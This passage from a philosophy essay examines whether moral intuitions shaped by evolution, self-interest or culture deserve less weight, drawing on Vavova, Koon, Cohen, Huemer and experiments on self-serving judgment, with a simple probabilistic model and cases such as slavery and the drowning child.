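Kahane objects that this is too weak, because an evolutionary explanation can also undermine one person's belief that the attitude is justified, if that belief rests on intuition. Parfit calls it an open question whether the attitude is justified, but Kahane thinks it may not be open if only intuition could support the attitude.

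The model supports Kahane on this point. The same b reduces the evidential value of both one person's intuition and everyone's agreement, so nobody can concede that agreement proves little and then rely on their own intuition. Still, Parfit was right to single out agreement, because it loses the most evidential value. When b rises from 0 to 0.5, the ratio for one person falls from 4 to 1.5, while the ratio for ten unanimous people who share the bias falls from over a million to 1.1.

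### What should you do when you learn of an influence?

Some explanations of a belief also justify it. White (2010) gives an example in *You just believe that because*. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes his belief and is a good reason for it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between truths that depend on meaning alone and truths that depend on the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen's explanation for why he accepted the distinction was that he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

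Ronald Dworkin suggested that people whose upbringing explains their moral beliefs could count themselves lucky that it led them to the truth. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argues that this is often irrational. She imagines an experiment in which you read some data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that a video they had shown you contained subliminal cues for half of the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues believed what the cues suggested. They won't say which half you were in. You can't reason that, since pet therapy works, you were lucky enough to avoid the cues. You have to estimate the chance that you are mistaken without relying on the belief or your arguments for it.

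Vavova concludes that we should revise a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. She adds that a 70% chance of having seen the cues should worry you much more than a 30% chance, but that even 30% is some reason to worry. With r still at 0.8 and even starting odds, your confidence that pet therapy works should be about 66% if the chance is 30%, and about 55% if it is 70%. Vavova doesn't give a general formula, because how much to revise depends on how bad the influence is and how much reason you have to think it affected you.

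White argued that discoveries like Cohen's are worrying only because they reveal something else, such as disagreement with people who are equally well informed. Vavova replies that we would have just as much reason to worry if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief. The model supports her reply, because a shared bias can eliminate disagreement and makes unanimity almost no evidence that the belief is true.

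White also suspected that demanding independent support would lead to general skepticism. We can't show that our senses are reliable without using them, so he thought it must sometimes be legitimate to use our own reasoning to endorse it. Vavova answers that her principle tells us to revise our beliefs when we have independent reason to think we are unreliable, not whenever we lack independent proof that we are reliable. Nobody has given us such a reason to distrust our senses in general.

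Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, defends a similar requirement as part of calibrationism, the view that evidence about how reliable we are should affect what we believe. In his example, a colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee which makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home, he sees what look like three geese in a field. He can't argue that the geese are real and so the drug must not have affected him. Koon thinks Alex is no longer justified in believing the geese are there, however vivid they look.

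The model suggests a slightly milder conclusion. If the drug always produces this sight in anyone it affects, the likelihood ratio is at most 2, so what Alex sees is still weak evidence of geese. The difference is mostly in presentation, because Koon talks about keeping or abandoning beliefs to simplify the discussion, and notes that calibrationists usually talk about degrees of confidence.

Calibrationism also bars the landlord from lowering her estimate of b on the grounds that rent control seems unjust to her. She also may not start with high odds that it is unjust if her only reason for those odds is the intuition she is about to assess, because she would then be counting that intuition twice.

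Some philosophers reject the independence requirement. Thomas Kelly, for example, thinks we should respond to all our evidence together, including the evidence we may have misjudged. Koon admits he has no decisive argument against this view and that the requirement is the least secure part of his case. But he points out that even on Kelly's view, evidence of unreliability will often defeat a belief.

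### Can we discover that our moral sense is unreliable in general?

So far we have taken r to be 0.8. If r were 0.5, people who escaped the bias would do no better than chance, and every verdict would have a ratio of 1, including verdicts against the bias. Discounting particular intuitions therefore depends on b, while an argument against all of them can succeed by showing that r is 0.5. Vavova and Koon disagree about whether such an argument could be based on evolution.

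Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* presents a dilemma for debunkers. A debunker who says that evolution misled us must assume that true moral beliefs differ from the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce. If we may make moral assumptions, such as that pain is bad, we can use them to find which of our evolved beliefs are true and correct the rest. If we may make none, we have no idea what the moral truths are like, so we can't say that evolution led us away from them. She compares this to being asked whether two sealed boxes contain the same sorts of things when we don't know what is in either.

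Koon replies with a case in which someone seems to learn that a source is unreliable without knowing anything about its subject. A physicist gives Pete a clicking black box and tells him that it detects morphic resonance fields, which Pete has never heard of. Pete then learns that the manufacturer designed it as a metronome and threw it away because it couldn't keep time. Koon thinks Pete should stop trusting the box as a detector, even though he has no idea what the fields are like. Things made for one job can rarely do another job picked at random. The heart evolved to pump blood and can't do arithmetic. So if our moral sense evolved to promote cooperation, Koon thinks it is unlikely to detect the moral truths realists believe in.

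*Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2024) adds the case of a belief chosen by roulette and argues that the evolution of morality was relevantly similar. Vavova had considered a case like this, in which someone decides who the nineteenth US president was by drawing a name from a hat containing all forty-five. She says we know this method is bad only because we already know that nothing connects the slip of paper to the right answer. We can't assume the same about evolution and morality without assuming something about morality.

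Pete's case seems to me less decisive than Koon thinks. Pete's only reason to trust the box was what the physicist told him, and the serial number takes that reason away. That is enough to explain why he should stop trusting the box, even if he has no positive evidence of error. People who trust their moral intuitions because things seem that way to them aren't relying on testimony like the physicist's. But the case does show that we can lose confidence in a source before we know what it gets wrong, which may be all a debunker needs for r to fall toward 0.5.

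### What the model leaves out

We can test Alex's eyesight by walking into the field, but we have no comparable way of measuring r for moral questions. The model also treats an intuition as a yes or no. But a bias might make an intuition feel stronger, in which case a very strong intuition could be more suspect than a mild one. The landlord may also have arguments about housing supply that we can assess without asking why she believes them.

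In the model, we know which way the bias pushes. Vavova points out that we sometimes don't, and may then be unable to correct for it. If b is 0.5 but the bias is equally likely to push either way, a verdict in either direction has a ratio of about 1.9. Both verdicts lose weight, and neither can be exempted for going against the bias.

The greatest difficulty is that we rarely know b, the strength of the bias. For a single verdict, we can use our average estimate. If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, we should treat the verdict as if b were 0.5. But we can't do this when many people agree. Suppose ten people agree, and b is equally likely to be 0.1 for all of them or 0.9 for all of them. Even if the bias then affects each person independently, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2, compared with 58 if we knew that b was 0.5. Uncertainty about the strength of a bias therefore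 weakens the evidence from agreement much as a shared bias does. Only evidence about the particular influence, such as experiments on self-interest, can reduce that uncertainty.

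## Should we distrust moral intuitions that favor ourselves?

Huemer thinks we shouldn't rely on people's intuitions about moral questions in which they have a stake, unless those intuitions have independent support. He compares such people to jurors a court would exclude. The comparison is inexact because a court can replace the defendant's brother with a stranger, but some moral questions affect everybody, so nobody impartial is available. We can also give an intuition less weight without excluding it entirely, which a court can't do with a juror.

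Most people with a personal stake in a moral question don't think they are biased. Someone with money to spare may see little wrong in keeping it, and someone who enjoys meat may see little wrong in killing animals for it.

### The drowning child

In Singer's version of the drowning child case, you are on your way to give a lecture when you see the child in the pond. You can easily pull the child out, but you will muddy your clothes and miss the lecture. Singer compares this with sending money to protect children in poor countries from malnutrition and disease, which may also cost you only a few luxuries.

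Singer and Unger can repeat the argument after each donation. Suppose you have already given away most of your income when you come to the pond. You would still have to save the child, so they would say you still have to make the next donation.

The intuitions about the pond, famine relief and conspicuousness conflict. Singer and Unger reject the intuition that giving nothing to famine relief is not seriously wrong. A skeptic would instead withhold judgment.

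Self-interest gives us a reason to treat the three intuitions differently. If you have money to spare, the intuition about famine relief lets you keep it. Following the intuition about the pond would mean missing a lecture and getting your clothes dirty. The intuition about conspicuousness takes away an excuse for not giving. So self-interest could explain only the intuition that Singer rejects. How much this matters depends on how strongly self-interest affects moral judgment, which psychologists and economists have tried to measure.

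### Experiments on self-serving judgment

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had people negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the case materials, and others learned afterwards. Those who knew beforehand were less likely to settle, apparently because they had interpreted the materials in their own favor.

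Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People again settled less often when they learned their roles first, and how they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner's conclusion that the replication succeeded therefore seems generous.

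Bocian and Wojciszke (2014), in *Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Actions*, report three experiments in which participants watched someone break a rule or cheat for money. Participants judged the behavior much more leniently when they themselves gained from it. They also liked the wrongdoer more, and this liking accounted for their leniency. When the experimenters gave them a reason to dislike the wrongdoer, the bias disappeared.

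These early samples were small, and two of the estimates came from only 40 people each. *When Dishonesty Leads to Trust* (Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke, 2016) describes a larger version run by the same team. Each participant watched by webcam as another student, working for the experimenters, was supposed to do ten sums without outside help. In the cheating condition, she took out her phone after four sums and used its calculator. Each correct answer earned $0.50, either for her alone or for the participant as well. Participants who saw her cheat rated her honesty and fairness at 4.3 out of 7 if only she gained, and at 5.7 if they gained too. The difference (d) was 0.79 standard deviations.

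The 113 participants then played a game in which they could entrust money to her. Among those who had seen her cheat, people who had profited entrusted her with about 75% of what they could, compared with about 55% for people who hadn't. So the lenient ratings seem to have been sincere. But even people who profited rated her lower when she cheated than when she didn't. Some of the leniency may have been reasonable, because cheating that earns money for someone else can look less selfish.

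Larger recent studies find smaller effects. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, report five preregistered experiments, whose hypotheses and methods they published in advance. In three of these, about 1,900 participants read about wrongdoers such as a student who cheated in an exam or a politician who took bribes. Participants judged the wrongdoer's character more favorably if they stood to benefit. The effect was between d = 0.25 and d = 0.39, a third to a half of the effect in the calculator experiment.

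People also judge themselves slightly less harshly than they judge others. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2023) asked 391 Americans to imagine that a self-driving car had hit a pedestrian after its owner chose an aggressive driving mode. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average judgment was −36 when the owner was someone called Alex and −33 when the owner was the participant.

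### Can we correct for it?

Lu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the bias. Telling participants that they would have to justify their judgments never reduced it. Teaching them about the bias beforehand seemed to remove it in one experiment but failed in another.

Learning about the bias may not have fully removed it in that experiment. Participants believed that they had made almost twice as many typing mistakes as a partner, and that a third person was dividing a £1 penalty between the two of them. Participants who had not learned about the bias gave a higher moral rating to an unjust decider who took only 25p from them than to a just one who took 75p. Those who had learned about it rated the two deciders about equally. But someone with no stake would presumably rate the just decider higher, so equal ratings may still reflect some bias. The experiment had no uninvolved judges to show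 what an unbiased rating would have been.

Careful thought may not help much either. Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, expecting this to stop them from correcting their first reactions. Across six preregistered studies with 1,680 participants, the bias was not consistently stronger under these conditions. This counts against Rawls's hope that we can rely on judgments we make calmly, though he also excluded those in which we stand to gain.

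Conscientious people cannot assume that they are exempt either. *Individual differences in the self-interest bias in moral and justice judgments* (Bocian and Miazek, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,473 participants, in which the bias was stronger in greedy people, as expected, but also in people with a strong sense of themselves as moral. Konrad Bocian worked on all of these studies except the ones on bargaining, so independent replications would be valuable.

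### How much weight does the famine intuition lose?

These results allow a rough estimate of b, the probability that self-interest determines a verdict regardless of the truth. Suppose that people without a stake would split evenly between leniency and blame, and that their judgments follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.25 to 0.39 standard deviations would then make 60% to 65% of people lenient. Self-interest would have reversed 20% to 30% of the verdicts that would otherwise have gone against it, so b would be 0.2 to 0.3. A verdict in our own favor that would otherwise raise our confidence from 50% to 80% would then raise it only to between 66% and 70%.

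Suppose that exactly one of the three intuitions in the pond case is false, and that each was equally likely to be the false one before we considered self-interest. If b is 0.25 for the intuition about famine relief and zero for the others, the probability that it is the false one rises from a third to just under a half. If b were 1, the probability would rise to two-thirds, the maximum. Singer's solution becomes the most likely, but the skeptic still has some reason for caution.

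The real figure for b could be much larger than 0.25, since the participants had very little at stake compared with someone deciding whether to give away most of their income. It could also be smaller, because the experiments were about individual wrongdoers, and people may be less biased about general duties.

### Meat and the minds of animals

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2011), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, proposed that people who eat meat reduce their discomfort by thinking that animals have less of a mind. They showed 66 students pictures of a cow and a lamb, and said that one would go on grazing while the other would go to slaughter. The students attributed less mental capacity to the animal going to slaughter (d = 0.40).

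Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated this with 959 American meat eaters and found the same effect (d = 0.30). The difference was small, with averages of 4.66 and 4.81 on the seven-point scale. They also confirmed that people attribute less mind to the kinds of animal they are more willing to eat. But people who were more willing to eat animals in general attributed only slightly less mind to them (r = −0.06).

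The replication did not include Bastian and colleagues' third experiment, in which people attributed less mind to animals when they were about to eat beef than when about to eat an apple. It also did not cover the earlier experiment in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), which measured moral concern directly and found that people who had just eaten dried beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals than people who had eaten nuts.

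These experiments may underestimate the bias. Everyone in the replication already ate meat. Any lasting effect of that habit would have lowered both ratings, so the experiment measured only the further effect of mentioning slaughter. Bagus, Thiede and colleagues, in *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals*, suggest that meat eaters adjust their views about animals to fit their diet during adolescence. The same pattern could also appear if the teenagers most troubled by meat stopped eating it.

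A bias about animal minds is easier to correct than one about values. If I think killing pigs is acceptable because they feel little, I can look at the evidence about what pigs feel. Vegetarians should look at it too, since they may have a motive to attribute more mind to farm animals, as Jacobs and colleagues note.

### Would the rule discount an enslaved person's judgment?

Huemer points out that poor people stand to gain if others accept a duty to help them. A rule against self-serving intuitions would therefore discount poor people's sense that the rich ought to give. Slavery makes the problem more serious. An enslaved woman who finds slavery wrong would benefit if everyone agreed with her, so the rule seems to discount her judgment. It also discounts the judgment of a slaveholder who finds slavery permissible. If b is the same for both, their verdicts cancel out in the model and we learn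 nothing from either.

One could reply that the rule applies only to intuitions that favor oneself over other people. The enslaved woman wants a freedom that the slaveholder already has, while he claims a power over her that he would never grant anyone over himself. But he could state his view as a general principle, such as that people may keep whatever they have lawfully bought. So we can't tell whose intuition is self-serving just from how they word it.

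A more useful test is whether each person would reach the same verdict if their roles changed. If the woman would still find slavery wrong after becoming rich enough to own slaves, then her interest did not determine her verdict, and we have no reason to discount it on that ground. We need to ask what would seem right to her in the new role, not what she would want. A judge who changed places with a convicted thief would want to go free, but might still think the sentence fair.

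People are poor at predicting their own reactions. According to Bocian and colleagues, people are unaware of self-interest bias because they leave out their emotional responses when they forecast their moral judgments. The bargaining experiments suggest that a better test is to have people form an opinion before they learn which side they are on, though this is impossible for a role they have had since birth.

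We can also ask whether disinterested people agree. Most people in the West today find slavery wrong, although they neither own slaves nor expect anyone to enslave them. If the enslaved woman's verdict and the slaveholder's cancel out, even one disinterested person's verdict is enough to decide between them. This supports the judgment that slavery is wrong, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because it would be odd if the woman could trust her own judgment only once a disinterested person agreed with her, especially in a society where no free person did.

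I think the best answer is that the enslaved woman has more than an intuition to go on. A court that keeps a victim off the jury still lets her testify. The enslaved woman can likewise describe beatings and the sale of children, and other people can check what she says and judge for themselves. She may also have intuitions that don't serve her, such as that it would be wrong to enslave the slaveholder's children. The rule lowers the weight of her intuition about her own case, but it gives no reason to ignore her testimony or her other intuitions.

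Impartial people sometimes side with the worse-off party and sometimes with the better-off one. *Self-Serving History* compares the fairness judgments of winners and losers in a negotiation with those of impartial spectators. When the inequality came from the two parties' shared history, the losers' judgments were closer to the spectators' than the winners' were, and even the losers asked for less than the spectators thought they should get. When the two had separate histories, the winners agreed with the spectators, and the losers wanted more than the spectators thought fair. So people with a grievance may or may not be exaggerating it.

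### Power as a second bias

The rule about self-interest, used alone, would give full weight to an enslaved man's intuition that slavery is permissible, because that intuition goes against his interest. But slaveholders had a good deal of control over what enslaved people heard about their place in the world, so he might have come to find slavery permissible whether or not it was.

Such control resembles the social forces, many of them patriarchal, that may warp our intuitions according to an objection Cameron (2014) discusses in *A Feminist Defense of Moderate Moral Intuitionism*. If these forces do warp our intuitions, people who benefit from an arrangement have both their own interest and the opinions around them leading them to favor it, while these two influences conflict for people it harms.

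Suppose that, in the model, there is an even chance that some bias fixes each person's verdict. Any bias the slaveholder has favors slavery, so his approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the enslaved person's bias is equally likely to be self-interest or indoctrination, their verdict has a ratio of about 1.9, whether they condemn slavery or approve of it. We should therefore discount both people's verdicts, but give more weight to an enslaved person's condemnation of slavery than to a slaveholder's defense of it. Standpoint theorists go further and argue that people at the bottom of a hierarchy often understand it better than those at the top.

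Agreement among slaveholders would add little evidence that slavery is acceptable, since they share the same interest. *Moral Tribalism*, a study with Polish and British participants, argues that people judge actions as more moral when those actions benefit their own group, so even a slaveholder who didn't personally need slaves might defend other slaveholders.

Drawing on the philosophers Michele Moody-Adams and Cheshire Calhoun, Cameron responds to the objection by arguing that people can be morally responsible even when their society has warped their intuitions, which suggests that they can still come to know better. A skeptic could reply that if they can't know better, perhaps they aren't responsible. Cameron accepts that important mistakes are likely to remain and recommends treating Sidgwick's four tests as values to weigh, not as tests to pass or fail. This seems wise for the test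 of agreement among competent judges, because powerful people often help decide who counts as competent.

### Is it rational to put yourself first?

Crisp and his critics Rachels and Alter disagree about whether we can trust the principle that it is rational to pursue one's own interest. The replies that helped with slavery don't help here. Changing roles makes no difference, because the principle applies equally to everyone, and we can't ask disinterested people, because everyone has interests of their own. Everyone is in the position of the ten landlords who agreed about rent control, and there is nobody with an opposing interest to consult.

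In Crisp's favor, self-interest does not explain very well why the principle appeals to us. It would suit me better if everyone else put my interests first, but according to the principle they should pursue their own. The principle can also require me to go to the dentist when I would much rather not.

Rachels and Alter's evolutionary explanation of why we care especially about our own pain and death avoids this problem. Crisp could answer that caring about something differs from judging that one has a reason to pursue it. But if the principle seems true to us only because we care so much about ourselves, an explanation of why we care also undercuts the principle.

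Even if Rachels and Alter are right, we may have a reason to avoid our own pain, because pain may be bad whoever feels it. They cast doubt only on the extra weight we give to our own pain. To conclude that we should give everyone's interests equal weight, we would need positive support, such as Sidgwick's proposition that the good of any one person matters as much as the good of any other. Living by that proposition would require large sacrifices from people who are better off than most, so self-interest can't explain why it seems true to them.

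## Should we distrust moral intuitions that match our own culture?

Landlords and tenants have opposite interests in rent control, so we can compare their verdicts. People whose upbringing taught them the opposite of what ours taught us are harder to find, because most of our neighbors grew up with the same opinions we did. We have to look for them in other societies or in the past.

### The argument from upbringing

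Cohen (2000), in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, imagines identical twin sisters raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, neither can persuade the other, because each has already learned how to answer the other side's arguments. Then each realizes that if they had traded places as babies, she would now hold her sister's faith. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to keep their beliefs. People without a twin face the same problem, because a plausible story about an imaginary twin is just as worrying.

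Cohen himself grew up in a communist home in Montreal and remained an uncompromising egalitarian. He admitted that it would shake him to meet a twin from a more moderate home who could tolerate some inequality, even if the twin had no argument he hadn't heard before. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. If you know you have no good reason to prefer p to its rival q, it is irrational to believe p.
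2. You have no good reason to prefer p unless you can justifiably think your grounds for it are better than other people's grounds for q.
3. Many people can easily see that they believe p because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better than those of people who grew up believing q.
4. So their belief in p is irrational.

Cohen wasn't sure this argument was sound, but he couldn't find the mistake in it. The argument would apply to many religious and political beliefs that we don't normally regard as irrational.

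Huemer's version is about intuitions. Our society affects how slavery seems to us; we don't infer that slavery is wrong from our society's disapproval. If we had grown up among slaveholders, it would have seemed much less bad. This makes the moral version harder to answer, because while someone who has studied the arguments for a belief since childhood can point to them, moral arguments usually start from intuitions, which upbringing may also have shaped.

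### Practices are only indirect evidence

The argument assumes that people in other cultures have different moral intuitions. Huemer infers this mostly from practices such as polygamy, which occurs at least occasionally in about 85% of the societies in his dataset. That figure counts each society once, regardless of its population. Neighboring societies also copy each other's customs, so they are not independent data points.

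People can also continue a practice they dislike. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, warfare causes about 42% of male deaths. But a Yanomamö warrior told an anthropologist, "We are tired of fighting. We don't want to kill anymore." He explained that the other side could not be trusted. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, uses this example to show that a high level of violence may be weak evidence of what people want.

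In other cases, a powerful minority may impose a practice. If a few rich men have several wives each, the wives and the men left without one may not approve. Two societies can also share an intuition but disagree about the facts. People who think the harvest will fail without a human sacrifice may find killing as terrible as we do. Practices therefore probably vary more than intuitions do, although people who share a practice could also have different intuitions. For example, a man who can only afford one wife may see nothing wrong with having two.

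### What people in different societies judge

H. Clark Barrett and colleagues, in *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (2016), asked 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional, for their moral judgments. Participants heard stories in which someone did something such as stealing or poisoning, either deliberately or by accident. People in every society took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but how much these mattered varied widely. On Yasawa, an island in Fiji, intentions made very little difference to people's judgments.

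Trolley cases show a similar pattern. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (2020), found that in every country people were more willing to turn the trolley onto the side track than to push the man off the footbridge. On average about four in five accepted turning the trolley and about half accepted pushing the man, but the proportions varied considerably between countries. Fewer people accepted these sacrifices in places where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. The researchers suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone signals that one is a loyal partner. If that is correct, people in those places have a reason to condemn the sacrifice whether or not it is wrong. The participants were volunteers who had found the study online, so they may resemble each other more than the general populations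 of their countries do.

In both studies, people in different societies mostly agree about which of two acts is worse but disagree about how much worse it is, or whether it is acceptable. The argument from upbringing therefore gives a philosopher more reason to doubt that pushing the man is wrong than to doubt that it is worse than turning the trolley.

Other work finds more agreement between cultures. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 passages that treated one of these as morally good or bad, and 961 said it was good. The exception was from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where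 stealing openly could be admirable because it showed dominance. Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used software to extend the analysis to 256 societies in *Moral Universals* (2024), and found most of the seven values in most societies.

This evidence counts against the idea that morality is entirely a matter of local custom. But the seven values are general enough that a slaveholding society could honor all of them, since they don't specify who belongs to the group or what counts as property. Most of them would also have helped our ancestors survive, so the agreement across cultures could come from a bias that all humans share.

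Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, thinks that all human societies have enforced a few general norms, such as a ban on indiscriminate violence within the group. He also reports that every nomadic foraging society ever observed requires people to share food, particularly meat from large game, and that none lets one man give another direct orders. These norms often applied only within the group, and many foragers were constantly at war with their neighbors.

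### Sexual morality

The table sorts Huemer's examples from sexual morality by the signs of bias he mentions for each.

| Attitude | Strong feelings | Follows local custom | Evolutionary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygamy is wrong | Yes | Yes | |
| Homosexuality is wrong | Yes | Yes | |
| Bestiality is wrong | Yes | | |
| Prostitution is wrong | | Yes | |
| Incest is wrong | | | Yes |
| Promiscuity is worse in women | | | Yes |

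None of these attitudes has all three signs. Huemer offers evolutionary explanations for attitudes that are not specific to one culture, so the last two signs rarely appear together. The first two may not be independent, because people often learn from their culture what to feel strongly about. So although sexual morality as a whole shows several signs of bias, the case against any one attitude usually rests on one or two of them.

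The Pew Research Center's *Global Views on Morality* (2014) covers attitudes toward homosexuality in 40 countries. In Ghana, 98% of people said it was morally unacceptable, compared with 6% in Spain. We can use this gap to estimate b, the earlier model's probability of bias. Suppose that culture pushes Ghanaians toward condemning homosexuality and Spaniards toward accepting it, and that people who escaped this influence would judge alike in both countries. Then the 92-point gap is an average of b for the two countries. If b is 0.92 and people who escape the influence are right 80% of the time, a verdict that matches one's culture raises the probability that a claim is true only from 50% to 51%.

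This estimate is rough, because some of the gap may come from beliefs about what God commands, and because surveys measure opinions, which aren't always intuitions. But it is much larger than the estimate of 0.2 to 0.3 for self-interest, which came from low-stakes experiments.

The estimate applies to Spaniards as much as to Ghanaians. A Spaniard who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality has the intuition we would expect from someone raised in Spain. Similarly, the fact that many societies have some polygamy doesn't show that it is permissible, because people tend to approve of customs they grew up with. The evidence from culture weakens the intuitions on both sides, so Huemer's permissive conclusions depend on his assumption that acts are permissible by default.

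This assumption supports accepting homosexuality more clearly than accepting polygamy. When some men have several wives, other men may have none, and wives may have little power to refuse. Opponents can cite these harms without relying on a feeling that polygamy is wrong. Huemer's conclusion about polygamy therefore depends on how serious the harms are and whether a society could prevent them.

The Pew survey also found some agreement. In the median country of the 40 surveyed, 78% of people said it was unacceptable for married people to have an affair. The figure was lowest in France, at 47%. Local custom doesn't explain this agreement well. Huemer suspects that evolution explains it, though affairs also usually involve deceiving someone and breaking a promise, which people condemn outside marriage too.

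### When is it harmless to believe what you learned from others?

Everyone learns most of what they know from other people, so an influence from upbringing can't always be a problem. Cohen's own example was a belief he held at Oxford, that some truths depend on meaning alone. Most of his contemporaries at Harvard rejected it. He had chosen Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. In his second year he read an attack on this belief by W. V. O. Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher. He worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were not good.

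This didn't fully reassure him, because students at Harvard had studied the arguments too. Oxford may have offered a deeper case for the distinction than Harvard did, but Cohen could be fairly sure that Harvard offered an equally deep case against it. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions*, a 2008 blog post about Cohen's example, says we need more detail. If Harvard's reasons are just as weighty, and each side is just more familiar with its own, the discovery should undermine the belief immediately.

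Cohen contrasts this with someone who grew up believing that the earth is round. She might well have believed it was flat if she had grown up among people who said so, but this need not trouble her, because she has overwhelming grounds for thinking it is round. Her upbringing is harmless in a case like this because anyone can check the evidence, wherever they come from.

In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply to Cohen's work of the same title, Boot thinks the argument confuses what first caused a belief with what sustains it now. Upbringing may have given Cohen his belief, but he kept it because he judged Quine's arguments weaker. Boot also finds it strange to say that Quine and his Oxford opponent P. F. Strawson were both rational while their students were not, even though the students had the same arguments.

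Boot's distinction helps when a person has found new grounds for an old belief, but it doesn't help much with a moral intuition, because how things seem to us now may still be an effect of our upbringing. Boot grants that upbringing partly shapes how we reflect, and concludes that it is irrational to hold such beliefs without any doubt. That would mean giving intuitions less weight, as Huemer recommends.

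Another possible reply is that the same evidence can make it rational to believe either side. Vavova answers that even if so, you might be violating your own standards. For example, someone who values consistency can hold inconsistent moral views because of a bias they learned as a child, and evidence of the bias gives them a reason to check those views.

We can sometimes be justified in believing something without having grounds of our own. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) says he knows that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, although he couldn't explain how anyone calculated this. He trusts his society's experts. In ancient Greece, the same policy would have led him to believe that everything consists of earth, air, fire and water. But he thinks the failures of other societies' experts don't matter here, because modern science is a reliable way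 to date the Earth. If our society also arrived at its moral views by a reliable process, we could trust those in the same way.

Cultural influence thus seems harmless if we have independent grounds for a belief, or independent reason to think our culture had a reliable way of reaching it. Science meets the second condition because its predictions succeed in ways that people from any culture can observe. It is much harder to show that a society's moral views meet it.

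### Does the rule count against opponents of slavery?

Huemer's second rule is to avoid intuitions that few people share, that are specific to our own culture, or that lead us to approve of our society's practices and condemn those of others. An American slaveholder's intuition in 1750 that slavery was acceptable would have passed all three parts of this rule. It was common around the world, so it wasn't specific to his culture, and it didn't involve condemning other societies, since many of them also kept slaves. An early opponent's intuition that slavery was wrong would have failed the first part, because few people shared it.

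Applying the rule today gives a different but equally strange result. Nearly everyone now shares the intuition that slavery is wrong, but that intuition fails the last part of the rule because it counts in favor of how we live and against how many past societies lived.

We should give little weight to intuitions that approve of our own society's practices, because we expect culture to produce that approval whether or not the practices are right. Culture can explain why slavery seemed acceptable to people in slaveholding societies, but not why it seemed wrong to someone who grew up in one. Under the assumptions used earlier, the dissenter's verdict keeps its full likelihood ratio of 4, while the slaveholder's is close to 1. Widespread acceptance of slavery adds little evidence that it was right, because each of these societies had a custom that pushed its members to accept it.

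Even in ancient Greece, some people thought slavery was contrary to nature and unjust, according to Aristotle, who defended it. George Washington and Thomas Jefferson both came to support eventual emancipation in principle, though they went on holding slaves. Neither self-interest nor the customs of Virginia explains that judgment.

On this reading, my own feeling that slavery is wrong is weak evidence, because I grew up in a society that condemns slavery and would probably feel this way whether or not it were wrong. People who condemned slavery when those around them accepted it provide better evidence. Relying on their judgment is uncomfortable, but it is similar to relying on experts about the age of the Earth.

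We shouldn't trust every dissenter, however. In a large society somebody will reject almost any moral belief, and some will do so because they grew up in a religious minority with its own customs. So we also need to consider the other rules. Krister Bykvist, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, quoted in *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, write that the self-interest of powerful people partly drove slavery and the common-sense morality of the time strengthened it. Intuitions in favor of slavery therefore had two suspicious sources. The intuition that slavery is wrong also fits with the widespread belief that it is wrong to hurt people for one's own gain.

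### Is convergence on liberal values evidence of moral truth?

Huemer tries to show that our society did reach its opposition to slavery by a reliable process. He describes a worldwide trend toward liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. Every country has now made slavery illegal. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 murders per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were democratic by the time he wrote.

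He argues that these changes were not random drift, because they fit together, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have affected nearly every society. Natural selection works too slowly to explain them. For example, genetic change within a decade could not have ended the American South's racial segregation laws in the 1960s. If each reform had a separate cause, such as industrialization for the end of slavery and something else for votes for women, it would be a coincidence that all the reforms were liberal.

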